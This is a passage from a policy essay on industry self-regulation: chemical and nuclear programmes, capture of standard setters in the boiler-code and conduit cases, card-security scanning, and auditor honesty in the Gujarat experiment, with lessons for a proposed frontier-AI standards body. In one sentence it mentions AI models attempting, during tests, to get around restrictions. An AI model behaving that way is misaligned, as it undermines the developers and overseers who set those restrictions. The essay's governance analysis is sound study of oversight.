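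The comparison with the years before the programme is also discouraging. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to companies outside it.

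The evidence that the programme did harm is weak. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, although that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. The study measured routine pollution, while the programme was partly a response to a catastrophic accident. Still, it is hard to find any sign in these figures that joining made a company cleaner.

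King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A member could enjoy some protection from lawsuits and campaigners without spending much to reduce pollution. In the inequality for when a firm obeys, the chance of detection and the penalty were both close to zero. A shared reputation also gives firms less reason to police one another than a shared fishery gives fishermen, because a chemical association can protect its members' name with better publicity, while fishermen can't restore fish stocks that way.

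This explanation is plausible but can't be tested with this data, because no member faced penalties. King and Lenox describe their study as a single case and hypothesize that penalties from "informed outsiders" are needed.

Yosie, defending the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

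Outside verification makes it harder for a company to claim progress it hasn't made, but it does little to stop companies from setting themselves easy targets. The King and Lenox data end in 1996, so they don't cover pollution under the new system.

### An inspection by people from other plants

According to the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), President Carter set up a panel after Three Mile Island, and nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on its recommendation. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, says in his slides *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that the founders issued an ultimatum making membership mandatory.

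INPO inspects plants against objectives that it develops with the industry. Ellis calls this an "open book quiz", because the plants know the questions in advance. An evaluation in the 1980s went roughly as follows:

1. INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants visited the site and watched employees at work.
2. The team wrote up each problem with a recommendation, and noted whether earlier visits had found the same thing.
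3. INPO sent the main observations to the utility's chief executive, who then attended an exit meeting.
4. INPO graded the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and kept the grade confidential.
5. Plants with low grades got follow-up visits, and INPO could bring forward the next full evaluation.

Inspectors from other plants know where to look for trouble, and they can take good ideas home. But they might go easy on a plant whose staff could inspect theirs next year. INPO's own staff reduce that risk. Reporting to the chief executive also reduces it by making it much harder for a plant manager to hide a bad result.

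Insurers also see INPO's evaluations. In 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for utilities, made access to the evaluation reports a condition of insuring the Philadelphia Electric Company's reactors. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds operators accountable. The arrangement resembles the fire insurers' early support for UL, except that the utilities own their insurer and share its losses.

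### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's low grades had little visible effect on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, until the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed it. The fullest account is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO warned the chief executive about declining performance after its visit in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate told him that standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the NRC also criticised the company's management and fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors. INPO returned that autumn, saw improvement in some areas and raised the grade to 4.

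On 31 March 1987, less than six months after that visit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered both reactors to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faults managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. People interviewed in the company's internal investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

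INPO had noticed weak supervision but apparently not the sleeping, as people tend to stay awake when inspectors are watching. Reports of the sleeping came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They complained to managers first and went to the NRC when that failed.

After the shutdown, INPO pressed much harder. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In September, INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When the company refused to show INPO the records of its investigation, Pate phoned the chief operating officer and insisted until he gave way.

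Pate's January letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior management and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs over it. He also wanted the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC to have copies. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

The resignation came about three weeks after INPO's letter, when the plant had already been shut for ten months and the NRC had rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. INPO had been criticising management since the end of 1984, but the company had mostly been defensive. The shutdown probably made the board listen, and INPO gave it a detailed case against the people in charge.

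### Why INPO had more force

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island. He considers INPO a powerful cause of the change. He calls the operators hostages because another bad accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them, including those that ran their plants well.

But Rees did not think that shared reputation was enough. King and Lenox summarise the differences he saw from Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, they competed less, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two programmes differed in other ways as well:

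| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A minority of chemical firms, though most production | Every US utility with a nuclear plant |
| Who checked | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| Competition | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited, since utilities served separate regions |
| Who could act on a bad result | The association, which had expelled no one | The regulator, the insurer and the utility's board |

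Nobody can tell how much each difference mattered by comparing only two industries that differ in so many ways. Peach Bottom is some evidence that the regulator mattered, because membership, peer inspection and limited competition were all in place there for years before the company changed course.

Ellis admires INPO but doubts that other industries can copy it. Nuclear operators had a single accident that changed their industry, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect from one another. He says medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all considered something similar.

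The clearest call for a body like INPO came in the oil industry, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated wanted oil companies to create one. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation. In its chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission concluded that offshore companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough either.

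The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, may be reducing its oversight. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but operators may listen to INPO partly because the NRC can close their plants. If so, fewer NRC inspections could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

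New companies are also less convinced that they need INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might join later. Most would-be developers have never built a reactor. INPO still tells them that one accident would threaten the whole industry, but that warning may be less persuasive to a start-up trying to build its first reactor before its money runs out than to a utility that already has ten.

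### How much safer did the plants become?

American reactors improved a great deal. By Ellis's figures, the typical plant could produce about 91% of its maximum output from 2007 to 2014, up from what seems to have been 63% when INPO began. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper for a federal commission, found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since the accident. Reported injuries and illnesses were a fifth to a quarter of the rate in fossil-fuel plants.

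INPO's share of the credit is much less certain. The NRC was getting stricter too, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes, and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But there were no American non-members to compare INPO's members with.

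INPO's goals often align with the utilities' profits, which makes the improvement easier to believe but harder to count as self-sacrifice. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility would want to avoid those shutdowns even if it didn't care about the industry's reputation. Chemical companies had less to gain from many of the pollution cuts that Responsible Care was supposed to encourage.

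Low injury rates can also be poor evidence about the risk of disasters. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and it operated the Deepwater Horizon well. Slips and sprains have different causes from explosions, so a company can get better at preventing minor injuries without reducing the risk of an explosion.

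American nuclear plants have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but they have had near misses. Lyman (2009) considers the most severe recent one to be at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, where the NRC had let the operator postpone shutting down the reactor for a leak inspection at the top of its vessel. So a strong regulator and a demanding private body can both miss a serious problem. Because meltdowns are so rare, a few decades without one is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

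### What secrecy costs the public

INPO also collects reports of mishaps and sends its members the lessons it finds in them. It depends on plant employees to give candid accounts of what went wrong, and it shares the reports with the NRC on condition that the NRC not disclose them without INPO's consent.

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies under the freedom of information law. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), holding that the government can keep commercial information secret if a company supplied it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Department of Justice, *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand*, 1993).

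An earlier panel of the same court had pointed out that the NRC could order its licensees to produce the reports. The trial judge thought reports obtained that way would be less candid. That seems likely, since operators have good reason to say less when their words might appear in a newspaper.

This argument is much stronger for accounts of mishaps than for a plant's overall grade. INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst grade in the winter of 1985–86, but nearby residents didn't learn of it for about two years. They knew something of the plant's problems because the NRC was criticising it too, but they had no way of knowing that the industry's own inspectors thought so badly of it. INPO could publish grades, perhaps after a delay, without naming anyone it had interviewed. But managers might then hide more from the inspectors, or inspectors might become reluctant to give a 5.

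Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate. Stoneturn's team had eight weeks to study nuclear industry safety for the federal commission and could not get a meeting with anyone at INPO.

### Reporting mistakes without being punished for them

Aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that a 2014 European law requires certain safety occurrences to be reported and information about them to be exchanged. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can voluntarily report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot promptly reports it to NASA. In exchange, the regulator hears about dangers it might otherwise discover only after a crash.

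The Frontier Model Forum wants a similar division for AI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends compulsory reports to government for clearly defined incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. That concern is fair, but voluntary sharing also suits the companies, because they would decide which near misses anyone else heard about. The Forum says that sharing among six of its members has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

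Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about self-policing than King and Lenox. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't expect industry groups to govern frontier AI alone.

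Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which they say industry groups had been key to improving safety. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn how these groups can work, but it provides little evidence of how often they do. The chemical industry would have been a less encouraging third case. It is also unclear whether AI companies share a reputation the way nuclear operators do.

Incident reporting may be the easiest part for AI developers to copy, but they would still need to agree on what counts as a near miss. Nuclear operators can agree fairly easily that an emergency shutdown is worth reporting. AI developers would have to decide whether to report a model's failed attempts to get around a restriction during a test, which may happen many times a day.

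## Who controls what a private standard says?

Before AI developers can report near misses to one another, someone has to define a near miss, and the developers have an interest in how it is defined. Every private standard has this problem, which is usually called capture.

"Capture" can mean two things. Sometimes an industry weakens rules that bind all its members, as chemical makers may have done with their vague pollution code. In other cases, some firms use the rules against their rivals, for instance by getting a competitor's product declared unsafe.

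Weak rules mostly harm the public, who may never hear about them and would find it hard to sue. A rule aimed at a rival harms a company that has sales records, lawyers and a strong motive to complain. That is probably why the best-documented American cases are about rivals, so those cases don't show that this kind of capture is more common.

### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so heating boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay, so that ordinary turbulence in the water would not keep switching the burner off and on. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

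The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, wrote the safety code for boilers, and 46 states had adopted it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what happened next:

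1. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer.
2. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and it went out under another McDonnell & Miller executive's name.
3. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin.
4. Hardin answered the letter he had helped to write. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.
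5. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

Hardin warned in his reply that with a time delay there was no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out the flaw in this reasoning, which is that a device with a time delay can still cut off the fuel in time if the installer mounts it high enough.

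Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer months later and complained. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. By then James chaired the subcommittee. According to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a teaching case for engineers, he had stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion of the complaint and then helped draft the answer.

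ASME investigated in 1974, after a newspaper article about Hydrolevel's troubles. It cleared all its officials without discovering that James had worked on the original letter. His role came out the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and the insurer for $75,000. A jury awarded $3.3 million against ASME. The judge deducted $800,000 for the settlements and tripled the rest to $7.5 million, as antitrust law provides.

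In May 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three, although one of the six rejected the majority's reasoning. The Court held that a standard setter is liable for antitrust violations by people who appear to speak for it, even if it never approved their conduct and gained nothing from it. After a second trial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million, more than a third of its annual budget at the time of the ruling.

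Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair to hold ASME liable when it relied on volunteers and answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. The majority replied that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its committees. The majority seems to have the better argument, since only ASME could have checked Hardin's answer before it went out.

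### Allied Tube and the 155 new members

The National Electrical Code did much to make UL's mark hard to avoid, and a product missing from the code was very hard to sell. In 1978, most conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. That year Carlon, a manufacturer owned by Indian Head, asked the National Fire Protection Association to add plastic conduit to the code.

The association's expert panel first rejected the plastic and then approved it. The decision went to the annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote.

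Allied Tube, a maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would vote against plastic conduit. It paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which supported Carlon on the main legal question. The recruits included sales agents and a sales director's wife. The steel companies together had 230 votes, and the result was 394 to 390 against plastic conduit, according to the transcript of the US Supreme Court argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988).

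If all of Allied's 155 people voted as it wanted, the vote without them would have been 390 to 239 in favor of the plastic. Only 784 of the association's 31,500 members voted, so Allied could change the result by recruiting the equivalent of half a percent of the membership.

Allied had not broken the association's rules. The jury nevertheless found that it had "subverted" the way the association reached consensus, and awarded Carlon $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after tripling, plus legal fees. The trial judge then threw out the verdict. American antitrust law allows companies to lobby the government together, even deceitfully, and the judge thought the association was "akin to a legislature" because so many governments copied its code. Twenty-six states had adopted it word for word and 19 with changes.

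An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed 7–2 in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*. According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the protection for lobbying does not cover a company with a financial interest that conspires to influence a private standard setter, at least when the harm comes directly from the private decision.

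Carlon sought damages only for sales it lost through the code's influence on the market, not for those it lost because a state had made the code law. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a company can recover its losses when a government adopts a manipulated standard, which is when the standard does the most damage.

The steel companies may also have been partly right about safety. The lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. When the association finally approved the plastic in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three storeys.

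Justice Scalia asked why the technique the companies had used should make the restraint any less reasonable. Carlon's lawyer said competitors were free to speak, share accurate data and even publish a joint pamphlet against a rival's product, whatever their motives, but he objected to their swamping the vote. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because competitors are often the first to notice a real fault in a product but are the least suited to decide whether to ban it.

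### Retailers against the card council

The card networks control PCI DSS, which mainly binds merchants, so the worry is that the networks can write rules that others pay for. This doesn't quite fit either kind of capture, because the networks don't compete with the merchants they bind.

In May 2016 the National Retail Federation, a trade group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the PCI Security Standards Council. The federation's general counsel, Mallory Duncan, wrote that the council "fails to meet any of the principles" that the federal government had adopted for voluntary standard setters, Fortune (2016) reported. Those principles include openness, a balance of interests, consensus and a right of appeal. The federation also complained that the card networks had introduced chip cards "without any input" from merchants, banks and others affected, according to The Green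 Sheet. It wanted the FTC to stop using the council's standard, PCI DSS, as a benchmark for data security.

Stephen Orfei, the general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, said the council "strongly disagrees with the unfounded assertions" and was already in a productive dialogue with the FTC. The council had answered similar complaints more fully in a 2009 letter to several retail and restaurant groups, which told them that much of what they wanted, including a chance to comment on standards, already existed.

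The two sides were talking about different things, because merchants could comment on a draft but wanted a share in the decision. Retail Dive reported that the FTC had ordered nine companies in March 2016 to explain how they measured retailers' compliance, but the quality of assessments is a separate issue from who writes the standard.

Giving merchants control would probably make things worse, since they would be writing the rules that restrain them. Giving them a minority of the votes would be easier to defend, because merchants know what a requirement costs a shop, and the card networks have little reason to care about that cost as long as shops keep taking cards.

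### Do the usual defences work?

Standard setters try to prevent capture by balancing their committees, publishing drafts, hearing appeals and including members from outside the industry. ASME and the fire association already had some of these safeguards, so the two cases give some idea of where the safeguards fail.

The fire association's panels included manufacturers, electricians, builders and testing laboratories, and the panel in charge of conduit approved the plastic kind. The weak point was the open meeting, which could overrule the panel. Allied's plan would have failed under FSC's rules, which give each group a fixed share of the vote that it can't increase by recruiting. ASME's subcommittee also looked reasonably balanced, with a chairman from an insurer and a vice chairman from a manufacturer, but that didn't protect Hydrolevel because the chairman could send out an answer on his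 own.

Appeals did little for either company. Carlon lost before the association's standards council and then its board, although the jury found that it had a full and effective appeal. Hydrolevel got the letter partly corrected, but customers still doubted that its safety device was safe and avoided it.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, ASME began requiring five people instead of two to review each interpretation. It also started publishing interpretations, told people they could appeal, and made staff and volunteers sign a statement on conflicts of interest. Publication would probably have helped Hydrolevel the most, because the company would have learned about the letter much sooner. The extra reviewers might not have changed the answer, because the full subcommittee later endorsed part of Hardin's reasoning.

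ASME's reforms are good evidence that antitrust liability can change how a standard setter behaves. But the Supreme Court ruled on Hydrolevel's case 11 years after Hardin's letter, when the company was long out of business, and on the plastic conduit case eight years after the vote. Congress also reduced the threat of liability with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which lets a standard setter with open and balanced procedures avoid triple damages by notifying the government of its work. The companies that take part don't get this protection.

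Two lawsuits can't show how often the defences succeed, because people don't sue when a committee has worked properly. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) provides broader evidence, using surveys of American and European companies to study the international bodies that write product and accounting standards. It found that formal openness did not give companies equal influence. Companies did better when they heard about proposals early and had a well-organised national system to represent them, which tended to favour Europeans over Americans in product standards. The surveys recorded companies' own impressions, and the book is more about competition between countries than about capture. But it suggests that a comment period may achieve little if the important choices are made before the first public draft.

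### The people who know the most

A standard setter could avoid many conflicts by excluding anyone who works for a regulated firm, but it would lose most of its expertise. ASME's boiler code was about 18,000 pages long. James had played a leading role in writing the section that his company used against Hydrolevel, and probably few outsiders understood it as well as he did.

This is probably even more true of frontier AI, where the companies test models that outsiders have not yet seen. Rules written without the companies' staff could easily require tests that don't work.

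But a standard setter can use people's knowledge without letting them make every decision. James could have explained the boiler code to his colleagues and left the answer about a competitor's device entirely to others. His case also shows that it isn't enough for someone to leave the room during a discussion if they still help write the result.

### Who would count as frontier?

SAFA would set the threshold for which models need evaluation, and its three founders are among the leading developers. 李 reports a fear within the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help write the standards.

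Safety tests can favour large companies even when every company faces the same rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAFA's evaluations cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger company might support the rule purely for profit if it expected to gain more than $20 million a year from its rival's difficulties.

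If SAFA covers only models above a high threshold of capability, most developers would never pay for an evaluation. This is a good answer to the complaint about the cost to smaller companies, provided that the threshold tracks danger. A small developer with a very capable model should probably face the same tests as Google, though SAFA could charge it less. A biological weapon would be no less deadly because the model was small or its maker had little revenue.

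An exemption is less useful if customers start to expect a certificate, as American shops and inspectors came to expect the UL mark. If banks or hospitals insisted on SAFA's approval, an exempt developer would need a cheap way to apply for it.

Thresholds also don't help a capable open-weight developer, one that publishes the numbers that make up its model so that anyone can run it. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would favor its competitors, even though the rule sounds neutral, because an open-weight developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The competitors might still be right that being unable to recall a model is a serious danger, just as the steel companies may have been right that plastic was dangerous in a fire.

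SAFA could reduce the problem by stating the result it wants and letting developers show how they achieve it. Hydrolevel's device could have met a rule about the water level, but it could not meet Hardin's demand that the fuel stop immediately. For AI, a rule might require evidence that a model does not substantially help someone build a biological weapon, even after that person has tried to remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models would pass and others would fail. The founders' models would have to meet a similar test for theft.

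Outside members would help too, if they had votes. People being discussed for SAFA's leadership include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises the Commerce Department's AI testing center. He may be well qualified, but an OpenAI competitor could reasonably want him to stay out of decisions about its own models.

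Research on AI companies' political influence suggests that weak rules are a greater risk than rules aimed at rivals. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The interviews record what experts believe but don't measure how much companies actually changed policy.

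The founders could achieve both kinds of capture with one standard that requires exactly what they already do. Complying could still be expensive for a newcomer. The newcomer might sue over its own costs, but it would have no reason to complain that the standard was too easy for Google.

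## Do auditors report violations by the firms that pay them?

Even a strict standard does little good if auditors don't report violations. Firms usually choose and pay their own auditors and can replace them, as manufacturers can with testing laboratories. An auditor that reports a serious problem may therefore lose the client.

The inequality for when a firm obeys also applies to auditors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes a profit of $1,000 a year from each of 15 clients, and that one of them is breaking the rules. If the auditor reports honestly, it loses that client's $1,000. A false report could cost it its licence and all $15,000, but with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $150, so the auditor lies. At 20%, the expected loss is $3,000, so the auditor reports honestly. Honest reporting also costs the auditor much less if the client cannot replace it.

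The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors falsely passed about 29% of pollution readings under the ordinary system. Changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false passes by about 80%.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for filing inaccurate reports.

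Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

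The researchers worked with the regulator and moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors got a flat fee of about $900 per audit from a central pool, whatever they found.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
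- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. The study's estimates imply roughly the following:

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to the engineers |
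|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The readings for suspended particles, such as soot, were the clearest sign of invented numbers. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low.

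Several audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the new system. So the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

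The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. The plants most at risk of these penalties seem to have cleaned up because auditors reported their pollution honestly.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The pollution result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these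 numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat may be an unusually bad case, since everyone involved already thought the audits were unreliable. But the same conflict of interest exists in much richer markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

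### A shop with 35 security flaws

Online merchants that take cards also choose the firm that scans their site for weaknesses. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested how strict these firms are. The researchers built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They had six companies scan it, four of them approved by the PCI council. After each scan, they fixed only what the company demanded, then asked for another.

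All six companies passed the shop. The strictest left 7 of the 29 flaws in place, and the most lenient left 25. The four approved companies left between 7 and 18. A higher price did not guarantee a better scan. One company charged $495 a year and another $2,995, but the cheaper one used the other's scanning system and produced the same results.

The scanners missed some serious flaws. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, and none found the flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through the login forms. Such form flaws are hard to find from outside, and only one of the four general website scanners that the researchers tried found either of them.

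All six companies did detect that the shop's database was open to the internet, which means automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. The other four passed the shop anyway, as one would expect from businesses that want to keep their customers. They may also have honestly thought the problem was minor. The scans ran automatically, so any leniency was in the companies' settings and was not a favour to a particular client.

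Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 live websites that took cards, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have failed them. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed an official scan, since banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. The flaws also varied widely in seriousness. The most common, found on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts from other websites without checking for tampering. Only 5% left a database port open to the internet.

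These results describe scanners and websites in 2019, under an older version of the card standard. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing the approval test for scanning companies, and that it warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers. Scanners may well have improved. But customer feedback is a poor way to catch a lenient scanner, because a merchant that has just passed has little reason to complain that the scan was too easy.

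The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) ordered nine firms that do the fuller card assessments, including Verizon and PricewaterhouseCoopers, to disclose what other services they sold, such as investigations after a breach. Alston Privacy reports that each firm also had to give the percentage of clients it found compliant and its revenue from assessments. Data Protection Report (2016) adds that the orders covered how firms bid for the work and staffed it.

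The percentage of an auditor's clients that pass is useful and easy to request. A card assessor that passes everyone may simply have careful clients, but a regulator with limited time should probably look at that assessor first.

### Factories and forests

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas factories often hire auditors to check working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the results. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

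| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken nine training courses instead of two | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year made less difference than the one before.

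The 8% effect of payment is much smaller than any effect found in Gujarat. One likely reason is that brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't choose a more lenient auditor. If so, the power to choose the auditor matters more than the payment. But the two settings differ in many other ways. Short and colleagues also had no independent count of violations, so a longer list of violations doesn't prove that an audit was more accurate.

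In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. A manager could have unlocked the exits for the inspection, but the bars would have been much harder to hide. This case alone doesn't show that money influenced the auditors, because they could also have missed the danger through carelessness.

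Forest auditors have faced similar accusations. In March 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and 39 media partners published Deforestation Inc., a nine-month investigation. Vardar and Ünker (2023), in *Deforestation Inc*, reported for one of the partners, the German broadcaster DW, that green certifiers were validating products linked to illegal logging and abuses of Indigenous rights.

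ICIJ found that communities, campaigners and governments had accused more than 340 certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of these companies held a certificate when a government agency fined or convicted them. ICIJ also identified 48 auditing firms that had approved companies accused of such wrongdoing.

This count is a poor measure of how often auditors fail, because it covers 25 years and leaves out companies with clean records. It also includes accusations, which are not proof. But ICIJ thinks the true number is higher, partly because many government databases don't name the companies responsible. The auditing firms replied that such cases were a small percentage of their work. FSC's accreditor, Assurance Services International, said it had blocked 88 companies with FSC certificates in five years.

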